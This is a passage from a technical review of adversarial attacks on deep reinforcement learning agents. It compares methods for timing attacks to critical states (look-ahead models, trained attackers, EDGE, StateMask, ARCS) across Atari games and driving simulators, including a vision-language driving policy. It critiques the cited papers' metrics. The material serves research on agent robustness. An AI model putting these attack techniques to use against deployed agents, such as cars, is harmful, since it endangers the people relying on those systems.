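|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst value | 8 | 4 |
| Best minus average value | 2.70 | 2.67 |
| $c(s)$ at $T=1$ | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| $c(s)$ at $T=10$ | 0.23 | 0.14 |

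The worst action does twice as much harm in the first state as in the second. But at $T=1$ the second state has a much higher score, and an attacker with $\beta=0.6$ would attack only there. The first state scores lower because its two good actions split the probability almost equally, so neither gets much more than half. The two scores are equal at a temperature of about 3.3, and at $T=10$ the first state has the higher score.

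At very high temperatures, $c(s)$ approaches $(\max Q-\min Q)/(|A|\,T)$, so it ranks states the same way as Torrey and Taylor's gap. At very low temperatures, it approaches 1 in every state with a single best action, however small that action's lead. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes $c(s)$ in the same way as dividing $T$ by ten, so the effect of a given temperature depends on the game's reward scale.

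States with several good actions are common. Kos and Song checked the six actions in Pong and found only three effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. A victim that is certain it must move up may split its probability equally between two actions that both do so. The state's score is then at most 0.5, even if the point depends on the move.

When the probabilities come from a softmax over action values, using their logarithms avoids the problem. The difference between the largest and smallest logarithm is $(\max Q-\min Q)/T$, so the temperature changes the size of the score but not the ranking of states. This doesn't help with a policy network trained directly on rewards, because its outputs need not be proportional to any action values.

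### Preference and loss

The score $c(s)$ measures how strongly the victim prefers one action to another, but an attacker needs to know how much reward a wrong action would lose. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how closely the two are related. They saved the game at a chosen moment, replaced the agent's next $n$ actions with random ones, and let it play on. They defined the moment's true criticality as the average fall in discounted reward over many such runs. They then compared it with two variants of the score: the difference in log probabilities for A3C agents, and the gap in Q-values for agents trained with APE-X, a relative of DQN.

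In Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game, the relationship between the score and true criticality was noisy and weak. Many of the highest-scoring moments in Beamrider had a true criticality of about zero. In Pong, the A3C agent won nearly every point, but its score still understated the importance of some moments with mid-range scores, so a very good player's score can be a poor measure of criticality. The test used random actions, and the relationship might be closer for an attacker who can force the worst action.

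Even so, the score was useful once Grushin and colleagues calibrated it against measured losses. They turned it into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a set limit. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. An attacker could calibrate a score the same way, but only with a simulator that can return to a saved state.

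Without calibration, the same threshold is stricter for some victims than for others. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked frames in which the victim's action probabilities had low entropy. A given threshold selected far fewer frames for DQN victims than for victims trained to output probabilities directly. They suggest that converting Q-values into probabilities causes the difference. Still, changing a single pixel in an average of six out of 535 frames was enough to cut a DQN victim's score in Breakout from 224 to 13.7.

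How an agent was trained also affects how well the score separates critical states from others. Huang and colleagues note that an agent trained only to maximise reward may end up with a nearly deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. They trained their driving policies with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that also rewards randomness, so that the policy strongly favours one action only where the choice affects the return. Even then, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy without really varying its behaviour. An attacker cannot choose how the victim was trained. In one driving test, the preference score picked moments at which an attack was harmless.

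### Continuous actions and exact budgets

The formula for $c(s)$ assumes a finite list of actions. A policy that outputs a steering angle has a probability density instead, and the highest density depends on the unit of measurement, so switching from radians to degrees would divide it by about 57. If the density is a bell curve of fixed width, its peak is equally high in every state, and the score can't be used to identify which states matter. Huang and colleagues handled steering by dividing the range into 200 possible actions and comparing their estimated values. This is easy for one steering angle, but a robot with six joints and 200 settings for each would have $6.4\times10^{13}$ combinations.

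The threshold $\beta$ also does not determine the number of attacks. Lin and colleagues describe it only as "related to" the limit $\Gamma$ in their optimisation problem. An attacker could record undisturbed episodes and set $\beta$ so that the right number of steps exceeds it on average, but attacks change which states follow. Qu and colleagues found that attacked episodes were shorter, most clearly in Breakout, where the agent loses a life when it misses the ball.

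A counter like Torrey and Taylor's would enforce the limit exactly, but the attacker would then use its budget on the first $\Gamma$ states above the threshold, which need not be the highest-scoring ones. Raising $\beta$ avoids using the budget too early, but the episode may then end with attacks unused.

### Contradictory timing rules

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that published rules for timing attacks are "quite opposite". Some attackers strike when the victim strongly prefers one action, while others strike when the variance of its Q-values is low, hoping to stay unnoticed. In the example above, the variance is about 21 in the first state and 5 in the second, so a low-variance rule would choose the second, where less is at stake.

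Neither rule estimates both the chance that a disturbance will change the action and the harm the change would do. When the values are close together, a small disturbance is more likely to change the action, but the change usually does the victim little harm. When they are far apart, a change does more harm but may be impossible within the limit on the size of the disturbance.

Li and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a second agent, trained by DQN, that chooses between "None" and "Attack" at each step. Existing methods such as the fast gradient sign method then produce the disturbance. The attacker's reward is

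$$\tfrac12\,(r_s-r_a)+\tfrac12\,r_{ltr},$$

where $r_s$ is the share of attacks that changed the victim's action, $r_a$ is the share of steps attacked, and $r_{ltr}$ is the victim's lost reward as a fraction of the possible range. The first half encourages few but successful attacks, and the second encourages lasting damage.

The trained attacker scored higher than the strategically-timed attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five Atari games and three ways of producing disturbances. Its best result was 0.98 in Pong, where the strategically-timed attack scored 0.87. The scores use the same formula the attacker was trained to maximize, which gives it an advantage over a rule that was never tuned for that formula. The formula also gives fairly high scores to attackers that do very little. One successful but harmless attack, followed by none, would score nearly 0.5.

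The trained attacker has to learn each game separately. After training on Seaquest, it scored only 0.04 in Pong. An attacker can use the preference score in a new game without training, but still has to choose a new threshold and, for Q-values, a temperature.

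## Choosing moments by looking ahead or by training an attacker

The preference score uses only the victim's outputs at the current step, so it may not reflect an attack's later effects. An attacker can predict those effects with a model, or try attacks over many episodes and learn which ones work. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents one attack of each kind. Both choose when to attack and which action to provoke, and use Carlini and Wagner's method to compute the disturbance.

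### Predicting what follows an attack

The first, the critical point attack, uses a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At step $t$, the attacker first predicts the state $\hat s_{t+M}$ that the victim will reach in $M$ steps if left alone. It then goes through the possible sequences of $N$ actions, with $N\le M$. For each one, it predicts the state $\hat s'_{t+M}$ that would result if the victim took those actions and then returned to its own policy. A hand-made function $g$ measures how dangerous each state is, and the attacker compares

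$$\mathrm{DAM}=\big|g(\hat s'_{t+M})-g(\hat s_{t+M})\big|$$

with a threshold $\Delta$. If a sequence exceeds the threshold, the attacker forces it on the victim over the next $N$ steps. Otherwise it waits one step and repeats the calculation.

In the TORCS racing simulator, $g$ is the car's distance from the centre of the track. In Pong and Breakout, it is the distance between paddle and ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is about to get past the paddle. Sun and colleagues also tried predicted reward as the measure, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons.

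Because the attacker evaluates $N$ attacks together, it can find combinations that a ranking of single steps misses. In the worked example above, a two-step search would find the attack on $s_2$ followed by the one on $D$, provided that $g$ reflected the lost reward. But the attacker uses a fixed threshold and doesn't check whether waiting would do more damage. Using the absolute value is also questionable, because forcing a car from the edge of the track back to the centre scores as highly as forcing it from the centre to the edge. The paper describes choosing the most damaging sequence, but its pseudocode accepts the first one above the threshold.

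Sun and colleagues counted the attacked steps each method needed for a similar effect:

| Task | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | not tested | about 80 |

The antagonist attack is the paper's trained attacker, described below. The Atari counts appear to cover a single point or life. In Pong, six steps were 9.0% of the total, which implies about 67 steps, far fewer than in a full game. In Breakout, five steps were 4.5%. The paper contrasts its counts with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported, but the difference is smaller in its own runs, where look-ahead needed a third to two fifths as many attacks as the preference score.

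### Why the preference score chose the straight road

The difference is much larger in TORCS, where one attack timed by the look-ahead score had the same effect as about 80 timed by the preference score, in an episode of 400 steps. The preference score works only when the victim chooses from a fixed list of actions, so Sun and colleagues made this comparison on a victim trained with A3C that had only seven steering positions. On the same drive, the look-ahead score was high from step 105 to 135, as the car approached a corner, while the preference score was high from step 65 to 95, on a straight stretch where a wrong action did little harm.

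Sun and colleagues explain this by the higher rewards on the straight. That is only part of the explanation, because a reward that is high whatever the victim does gives it no reason to prefer one action. The reward formula seems to explain the rest. At each step, the victim receives its speed times the cosine of its heading angle, minus its speed times its distance from the track's axis. Both terms grow with speed, so on a fast straight even a slight turn of the wheel reduces the reward, and the victim learns a strong preference for driving straight on. However, it can correct a wrong turn there on the next step, so the total loss stays small, whereas near a corner the car is unstable and one wrong turn can put it off the track.

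The plot covers a single drive. For a second victim, which could steer to any angle, the attacker tested 200 angles at each step and predicted which would cause a crash within three steps. When Sun and colleagues carried out the attacks in the simulator, 81.5% of the predictions were correct. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often an attack causes a crash. If crashes were rare, predicting "no crash" every time would also be fairly accurate.

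### Training an attacker to choose

The antagonist attack trains a policy that takes the current state and outputs a number $p$ and an action $a'$. If $p>0.5$ and the attacker has attacks left, it makes the victim take $a'$. The policy's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The attack requires no prediction model or danger measure. The antagonist chooses both when to attack and which action to force, while the trained attacker of Li and colleagues chooses only when to attack.

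In MuJoCo, a simulator of robot movement, the antagonist had to attack one step in Hopper, two in InvertedPendulum, three in Walker2d and five in HalfCheetah to cut the reward sharply. Hopper and Walker2d normally end the episode when the robot falls, so one bad movement can lose all later reward. HalfCheetah has no such rule, which may be why it took the most attacks. In Atari, the antagonist needed three steps and the critical point attack needed two. A perfectly trained antagonist could learn to make the same choices as the critical point attack, so the extra step suggests that training fell short of the best policy.

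The antagonist's input doesn't include the number of attacks it has left, although the best decision depends on that number. Sun and colleagues trained a separate antagonist for each budget from one to five attacks, but this helps only until the first attack, which changes the number left.

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decoupled Adversarial Policy* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two decisions further. According to Fan and colleagues, its method takes disturbances from a database prepared in advance, and these make the victim take the chosen action with certainty. The method also cuts and pads the recorded trajectories, because attacked steps are rare in them. Fan and colleagues argue that such a database would be hard to build for a car, whose states and actions are both continuous. They also object to rewarding the attacker with the victim's losses, because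 their own victim earns reward for speed and the attacker might learn to slow the car down instead of making it crash.

Their own attacker receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It sees the victim's observation, the number of attacks left, and the action the victim is about to take. It can use the intended action to recognize when the victim is already making a mistake. However, to learn the intended action, the attacker must run the victim on the true observation and then replace that observation before the victim acts.

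Training episodes end as soon as the attacker has used up its budget, because the attacker then has no decisions left to learn from. This effectively gives later steps zero weight in training. But a collision a few steps after the last attack goes unrecorded, so the attacker may learn to save its last attack for moments when a crash would follow immediately.

### Collisions in an unprotected left turn

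Fan and colleagues tested the attacker in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a car turning left across traffic at a junction without lights. They trained four victims, one with FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps. They varied the traffic by changing the probability that a new vehicle appears each second. To produce the disturbances, they used either the fast gradient sign method or its iterative version, projected gradient descent. The table gives the range of collision rates across the four victims and, for the attacks, across both disturbance methods.

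| Chance of a new vehicle per second | No attack | Learned timing | Attack at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2–32% | 64–84% | 70–85% |
| 0.5 | 0–20% | 88–98% | 79–100% |
| 0.7 | 0–16% | 88–98% | 74–100% |

On average, learned timing caused collisions in 75% of episodes in light traffic and 93% at the two higher densities. Attacking at every step raised these rates to 81% and 95%, but used about seven times as many attacks. The rates were probably lower in light traffic because there were fewer cars to hit. Even an attacker that could replace the victim's actions directly caused collisions in only 70–84% of episodes there.

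About three attacks are nearly as effective as attacking throughout, but the results do not show how much of this is due to timing. No test combines the trained choice of action with three randomly chosen moments, and the paper's "random attack" provokes a random action at every step. The 2024 preprint also announces ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time. Its experiments vary the victim, the attack method, the budget and the traffic, but never remove the extra inputs or the early end of training episodes, so how much either contributes is unknown.

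The black-box label fits the decision about when to attack better than it fits the attack as a whole. The paper assumes that the attacker has no access to the victim's gradients, but both methods of producing disturbances normally use them.

### Attack efficiency

To compare attacks that use different numbers of steps, Fan and colleagues define attack efficiency as

$$\mathrm{AE}=\mathrm{CR}\cdot e^{-k\cdot \mathrm{ANA}},$$

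where CR is the collision rate, ANA is the average number of attacks per episode and $k=0.05$. Each additional attack lowers the score by about 5%. Against the PPO victim in medium traffic, the trained attacker caused collisions in 96% of episodes with 2.51 attacks, for a score of 0.85. Attacking at every step caused them in 98% of episodes with 17.42 attacks and scored 0.41.

The size of this advantage depends on $k$, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 0.05. With $k=0.01$ the scores would be 0.94 and 0.82, and with $k=0$ the constant attack would score slightly higher. A defender who can detect an attack after two or three disturbances would want a large $k$, while someone who cares only about crashes would set it to zero. Fan and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of 160% over constant attack in medium traffic, but the collision rates and attack counts they list give about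 120%.

The formula also counts crashes the attacker did not cause. In light traffic, the PPO victim crashed in 32% of episodes without an attack. An attacker that did nothing would therefore score 0.32, more than the constant attack using the fast gradient sign method, under which the car crashed in 70% of episodes with about 23 attacks. Subtracting the no-attack collision rate first would correct this.

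### How trained attackers spend their budgets

Fan and colleagues trained their attacker against the FNI-RL victim with limits of five to ten attacks per episode, and it averaged between 2.6 and 3.6 at every limit. The collision rate still rose from 86% at a limit of five to 94% at nine and ten. They suggest that a higher limit helps mainly during training, because the attacker can explore more situations. A successful attack also ends the episode, which leaves any remaining attacks unused.

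They also varied the attack limit after training. Allowing more attacks raised the collision rate, because some disturbances fail to produce the intended action and the attacker has to try again. A schedule planned for attacks that always succeed would include no repeat attempts.

In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the attacker skips situations whose value is below a threshold that depends on its remaining budget and time. This rule is similar to the one the exact recursion gives. The agent faces a contextual bandit problem, in which it repeatedly sees a situation and picks an action that does not affect the next situation. This makes choosing when to attack easier than in reinforcement learning.

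Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, show where an adversary spends a budget that it can also regain. Their setting differs from an observation attack in two ways: the adversary changes the probabilities of the next states, and the agent learns alongside it. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state $s'$ by a factor $\delta_t(s')$, which may not exceed its current budget $\eta_t$. Once the next state is known, the budget becomes

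$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(s_{t+1})}.$$

Suppose the agent normally slips with probability 0.1 and the adversary doubles this to 0.2. The probability of not slipping falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a factor of about 0.89. The adversary loses budget only when the outcome it made more likely happens. Its budget halves if the agent slips and grows by 12.5% if the agent doesn't. On average the budget stays the same, since $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times1.125=1$.

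The test environment was a small grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Whatever its initial budget, the adversary was most active at the start, when the agent was close to the lava. With a larger budget, it also learned to push the probability of a random move below the normal 10% when the agent was far from both the lava and the goal. It regained budget this way and used it when the agent neared the lava again on its way to the goal. Godbout and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual episodes. An observation attacker with a limited number of attacks can save them but not regain them, and it has the same reason to leave the victim alone when the victim is far from danger.

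### The cost of a model and the cost of training

Look-ahead requires a model accurate enough to predict several steps ahead. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 million frames recorded while the victim was learning, data that few outsiders would have. For the Atari games, they predicted the contents of the console's memory instead of the image, because an image does not directly give the position of the ball.

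Someone also has to design the danger measure for each task. Distance from the centre of the track works in TORCS, but a car turning left can be in the middle of its lane when another car hits it.

The same model works for any $N$, $M$ and $\Delta$, but using it can take a lot of computation. In TORCS, checking 200 steering angles over three steps takes 600 predictions at every step of the drive. A two-step attack would require checking 40,000 pairs of angles. A trained attacker needs only one pass through its network to decide, plus the computation needed to produce the disturbance.

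The main drawback of a trained attacker is the amount of training it needs. Sun and colleagues used 8 million frames for each MuJoCo antagonist. This is fewer than the prediction model needed, but the tasks differ. A prediction model also learns something from every frame, whereas an attacker rewarded only for collisions gets at most one reward per episode, and none until it happens to cause a crash. In the worked example, attacking $s_2$ alone earns nothing, so an attacker would have to try the attacks on $s_2$ and $D$ in the same episode before it could learn the value of either.

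A tight budget makes this worse, because the attacker tries fewer attacks in each episode. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, found that training became unstable under such limits. Their remedy starts from successful attacks by earlier attackers. They remove the failed episodes and many of the steps without an attack, which makes the attacked steps count for more, and train a set of networks to imitate the rest. A new attacker then learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour:

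$$\text{objective}=\text{usual PPO objective}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{adv}\,\|\,\pi^{e}\big),$$

where $\pi^{adv}$ is the new attacker's policy, $\pi^{e}$ is the imitated one and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The coefficient $\beta$ shrinks as the attacker's returns approach the best possible, so a flawed example does not hold it back for long. The attacker also receives a reward only for collisions that involve an attack, which removes the credit for crashes that would have happened anyway.

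With at most four attacks per episode, the unguided attacker caused collisions in 64% of episodes on average over three victims and two scenarios, and the guided one in 72%. Most of the gain comes from the TD3 victim in the left turn, where the unguided attacker averaged 39% and varied widely between training runs, while the guided one reached 81% with hardly any variation. Against the same victim merging onto a main road, guidance lowered the rate from 66% to 56%. In the other four cases, the gain was nine percentage points or less. Guidance therefore seems most useful for preventing failed training runs. Each attacker trained for 512,000 steps, about 37 times as many as its victim, and the guided version also needed 250,000 recorded samples from earlier attackers.

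### Learned timing with other kinds of disturbance

Two later attacks use learned timing, one against vision systems and the other to delay sensor data. In *Learning when to use adaptive adversarial image perturbations* (2023), an attacker alters the camera images that guide a vehicle and decides at each moment whether to attack, based on how capable its image attack currently is. Scores that measure only what is at stake do not account for this capability. The tests included a small drone flying in an office.

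In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) train an attacker to delay one of a car's sensors. In each attack, it replaces either the camera image or the readings of speed and planned route with those from ten steps earlier. Both inputs are genuine, but they describe different moments. Like Fan and colleagues' attacker, it sees how many attacks it has left and which action the victim intends to take. One part of its policy decides when to attack, and another chooses which sensor to delay. The second part learns only from steps with an attack, so all other steps have a weight of zero. Training episodes continue for a while after the attack budget runs out, so that the attacker also learns from collisions that happen after its last attack.

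Xiong and Chang tested it in the driving simulator CARLA on three victims: one trained with PPO, one with SAC and one with DARRL, a method meant to withstand disturbed observations. Collision rates were:

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Random delays of one sensor | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Learned delays of one sensor | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| Learned timing, changes to sensor values | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |

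The random and learned delays use the same disturbance, so the difference in their effects must come from the choice of moment and sensor. Comparing them gives better evidence for the value of learned choice than a comparison with a constant attack, although it does not separate the effect of timing from that of sensor choice. The DARRL victim was more vulnerable to changed sensor values than to delays, so the best attack depends on the victim as well as the moment.

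Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. The victim was a driving policy built on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and the learned attack delayed only its camera images. Learned delays caused collisions in 62% of episodes, while random delays caused none. The result needs to be replicated because the reported variances in the number of attacks may contain a copying error. They are almost identical to those for the PPO victim for all four attacks.

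These tests gave the attacker a generous budget: it could disturb 30 of at most 50 steps. After 800,000 steps of training, it disturbed 24 to 27 on average. Its choice of steps made a large difference, but it was mostly choosing which steps to leave alone. The tests do not show whether it could cause a crash with only two or three attacks, which were enough in the left turn.

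## Learning which states decide the outcome of a trajectory

The attackers in the previous section learn when to strike by trying attacks. Another way to find critical states is to learn from complete episodes and their results, giving each state a weight for how much it contributed to the result. Most of these methods come from research on explaining agents to people. Researchers test them by forcing the victim to act at random in the highest-weighted states and measuring how much more often it fails. Only ARCS, the last method below, also uses the weights to train an attacker.

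### Predicting the result of a recorded episode

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, work from recorded states, actions and final results, without access to the victim's network. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, first turns each step into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then assigns each step $t$ a single number $f_t$, using similarities between steps and between whole episodes. A linear formula predicts the result from these numbers:

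$$y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t + \text{noise}.$$

If the game can only be won or lost, a softmax converts such sums into probabilities. The coefficient $w_t$ measures the importance of step $t$. In the standard version, all episodes share the same coefficients, which form one trajectory weight vector, so step 57 has the same weight in every game, whatever is happening on the screen. This can work if the victim's games start and unfold similarly.

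For the attack, Guo and colleagues applied the model to 2,000 episodes that the victim had won and picked the 30 steps that were most often critical. They then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new episodes. The victim's win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, by 35 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker, and by 43 in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out. Randomizing only the top ten steps cut the win rate by 62 points in Pong but by less than 10 in the other two games.

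Four other methods of extracting importance from a prediction network cut the Pong win rate by only 20 to 30 points. In the two humanoid games, the best of them came within about two points of EDGE. The supplement to *EDGE* reports p-values of 0.35 and 0.28 for these differences, so EDGE's advantage is well supported only in Pong.

### Learning from video without action labels

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, do without the record of actions too. Their method, the Deep State Identifier, trains two networks. The return predictor $G$ estimates the return $y$ from the frames $s$ of an episode. The detector gives each frame a mask value $m_t$ between 0 and 1, which serves as its state weight. Multiplying the frames by their mask values fades out the ones with low weights. The detector minimises

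$$\lambda_s\,\underbrace{\ell\big(G(m\circ s),\,y\big)}_{\text{importance preservation}}+\lambda_r\underbrace{\|m\|_1}_{\text{compactness}}-\lambda_v\,\underbrace{\ell\big(G((1-m)\circ s),\,y\big)}_{\text{reverse}},$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\circ$ multiplies each frame by its own value. The two networks train in alternation, and the predictor always trains on complete episodes.

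The importance preservation term prevents the mask from removing frames that the prediction needs. A mask that keeps every frame would satisfy this term trivially, so the compactness term penalises each frame kept. With only these two terms, the mask can still discard a critical frame if another frame carries the same information. In one grid-world test, the discarded frames predicted the result with 89% accuracy and the kept frames with 88%. The reverse term prevents this by penalising any useful information left in the discarded frames. With all three terms, the same type of network reached 89% accuracy from the kept frames and 65% from the discarded ones. A recurrent network separated them better, with 98% and 56%.

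As written, the reverse term rewards wrong predictions, but a prediction that is reliably wrong still carries information about the result. When there are two outcomes, the published code avoids this problem by pushing the prediction from the discarded frames towards 0.5, which carries no information.

In the grid world, the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach a ball. Liu and colleagues labelled the states around picking up the key and opening doors as critical, then compared the detector's choices with these labels using the F1 score. This score combines the share of chosen states that were labelled critical with the share of labelled states that were chosen. The full method scored 80%. Importance preservation alone marked every state as critical and scored 69%, so 80% is a moderate improvement over no selection.

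### The Pong test and random frames

Liu and colleagues repeated Guo and colleagues' attack on the same Pong agent, training their detector on 21,500 episodes of 200 frames. They also attacked 30 randomly chosen states.

| How the 30 states were chosen | Fall in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Four other explanation methods | 20–30 |
| At random | 55 |
| EDGE | 65 |
| Deep State Identifier, trained on one policy | 78 |
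| Deep State Identifier, trained on ten policies | 86 |

EDGE did only about 10 points better than chance, and the four older methods did much worse. (The paper prints the random result without a minus sign, but its three other random tests all show falls of 50 to 63 points.) EDGE looks far more effective in Guo and colleagues' own comparison because it has no random control. The older methods may have favoured moments when the point was already decided.

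The detector was much less reliable on a victim that was absent from its training data:

| How the new victim differed | Random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| Amount of training | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Network size | 50 | 40 | 77 |

When trained on one policy, the detector did worse than random selection against all three kinds of new victim. Liu and colleagues suggest that each policy visits its own distribution of states, and that data from several policies covers more of them. That explains why the detector would lose its advantage, but not why it would do worse than random selection. It may be that the detector's 30 states are close together in time, so a wrong choice wastes nearly all the attacks, while random states are spread over the game and some fall at important moments. An attacker who can record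 several similar agents could avoid most of this problem.

### Signs of the result and causes of it

A network can predict the result without separating the causes of a loss from its signs. In lost games of Pong, EDGE gave the highest weights to the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake that decided the point came earlier, and a different action in the highlighted frames might not have saved the point. These frames may therefore be useless to an attacker, even though they are strong evidence of a loss.

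More accurate prediction does not solve this problem. In Pong, a network with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each step, predicted the winner with 99.9% accuracy, the same as EDGE. Yet attacking the steps it ranked highest lowered the win rate by 25 points, compared with 65 for EDGE.

The Deep State Identifier has two further weaknesses of this kind. First, its recurrent network reads each episode both forwards and backwards, so a frame's weight can depend on later frames, which may show how the episode ended and which an attacker does not yet have during the game. Second, in the grid world, the successful episodes seem to come from an optimal policy and the failures from one that explored at random, so the predictor could do well by recognising which policy was acting. The detector gave higher weights to opening a door with the key (81%) than without it (67%), but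 it may have learned the key's role or only that an agent carrying the key usually succeeds.

The attack is therefore essential evidence, because it changes the victim's actions and measures the effect. StateMask and ARCS make such changes while learning the weights.

### Randomising as much as possible without changing the return

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second policy, the mask, that runs alongside the victim. At each step, it either lets the victim's action through or replaces it with a random one. If $J(\pi)$ is the victim's normal return and $J(\pi_m)$ its return under the mask, the mask solves

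$$\min_m \big|J(\pi_m)-J(\pi)\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average share of random actions}\ge c.$$

In Pong, the mask can randomise the paddle's movement while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not as the ball comes back. The state weight is the probability that the mask leaves the victim's action unchanged. Training requires an environment where random actions are acceptable, usually a simulator. It does not require the victim's value function or parameters.

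A simple way to minimise the gap would be to raise the masked return when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, but this can oscillate around the target. Cheng and colleagues instead limit each update. If the old masked return is below the victim's, the new one must satisfy

$$J(\pi_{\text{old}})\le J(\pi_{\text{new}})\le 2J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

If the victim's return is normally 0.8 and the old mask lowers it to 0.6, any new return from 0.6 to 1.0 is at least as close to 0.8. The algorithm enforces this constraint only approximately, using the same first-order estimate of the return as *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Across ten games, the final masks changed the return by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

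The absolute difference matters for agents that play badly. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mask that maximises the return, but it explained partly trained agents less accurately. This is probably because such a mask replaces the agent's worst moves with random ones, which marks those states as unimportant even though the result depends on them.

An experiment tested the weights by forcing random actions in 10% to 30% of steps. It compared StateMask with EDGE and with two scores based on the victim's values: the state's value, and the gap between the best action value and the average. The table shows the fall in win rate, in percentage points, with 10% of steps attacked and then with 30%.

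| Game | EDGE | State value | Action-value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63 / 71 | 0.4 / 70 | 36 / 63 | 85 / 87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 3 / 12 | 15 / 62 | 29 / 62 | 36 / 62 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10 / 37 | 25 / 74 | 28 / 74 | 28 / 74 |
| Connect 4 | 33 / 76 | 26 / 83 | 23 / 70 | 35 / 86 |
| Breakthrough (board game) | 7 / 26 | 18 / 43 | 19 / 36 | 89 / 98 |
| StarCraft II | 70 / 97 | 77 / 97 | 72 / 97 | 83 / 97 |

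With a 10% budget, StateMask did the most damage in every game, although its lead in Kick-And-Defend was negligible. At 30%, the lead often disappeared. All four methods cut the StarCraft win rate by 97 points, which suggests that it had almost no room to fall further. Good selection matters most when the budget is small, so a comparison at a large budget can hide the difference between a good method and a poor one.

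The state-value score had almost no effect in Pong at 10%. This fits the earlier point that the value is high once the ball has passed the opponent, when no action matters. The comparison did not include a random control. EDGE did much worse in You-Shall-Not-Pass than in its own paper, where attacking 30 steps cut the win rate by 35 points. Its performance therefore depends heavily on the setup.

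StateMask can also miss states whose effects cancel out. If a random action gains the victim a point in one state and loses it a point in another, the total return is unchanged and both states look unimportant, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The worked example with four states shows a related problem if each attack is treated as a random action. The mask can randomise $s_2$ without changing the victim's return if it leaves $D$ alone, because the victim then earns 10 in $D$ instead of in $s_3$. StateMask would therefore mark $s_2$ as unimportant, although the best pair of attacks is on $s_2$ and $D$.

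The training objective includes a bonus for random actions so that the mask does not leave every action alone. Cheng and colleagues set this bonus to zero in five of the ten games, including StarCraft II and both humanoid games. Without the bonus, randomising a harmless step scores no better than leaving it alone, so the ranking of such steps may partly reflect chance. Training takes from 800 steps in CartPole, a simple balancing task, to 80 million in StarCraft II. *MAGIC-MASK*, an extension to several agents, lists the computation required among StateMask's limitations. *RICE* (2024) modifies StateMask and restarts an agent's training from the critical states it finds.

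### Searching for the most damaging states

Jiang and colleagues reverse the objective. ARCS, their attack through another agent in the same environment, includes a binary policy $\pi_M$ that also replaces some of the victim's actions with random ones, but chooses them to do as much damage as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_2\le N\le C_1.$$

Here $\pi$ is the victim's behaviour with the replacements and $N$ is the number of states where they occur. The experiments set $C_2=20$ and $C_1=40$. With a limit of two, the solution to the worked example is $s_2$ and $D$. Unlike preserving the return, minimising it under a budget accounts for attacks that work together.

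The return depends on which states the victim visits, and these change with every change to $\pi_M$. Jiang and colleagues therefore improve $\pi_M$ in small steps, using a surrogate for the true objective:

$$M(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s\rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)+C\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The first two terms are the same first-order estimate as before, where $\rho_{\text{old}}$ is the discounted occupancy under the previous version. The last term penalises large changes, which make the estimate unreliable. For a large enough constant $C$, the true return is never above $M(\pi)$, and the two are equal when $\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}$. Any change that lowers $M$ therefore cannot raise the victim's return. Because the previous version already contains random actions, its occupancy can include states such as $D$ that the undisturbed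 victim never reaches.

In practice, ARCS replaces $M$ with the clipped objective of PPO, which is easier to optimise but lacks this guarantee. The printed formula takes the smaller of two terms, which limits an update that maximises the objective but not one that minimises it, so an implementation would have to reverse the sign of the advantages.

Two penalties keep $N$ within its limits. The one for the upper limit is

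$$g_1=\frac{\big[\max(\nu_1+d_1(N-C_1),\,0)\big]^2-\nu_1^2}{2d_1},$$

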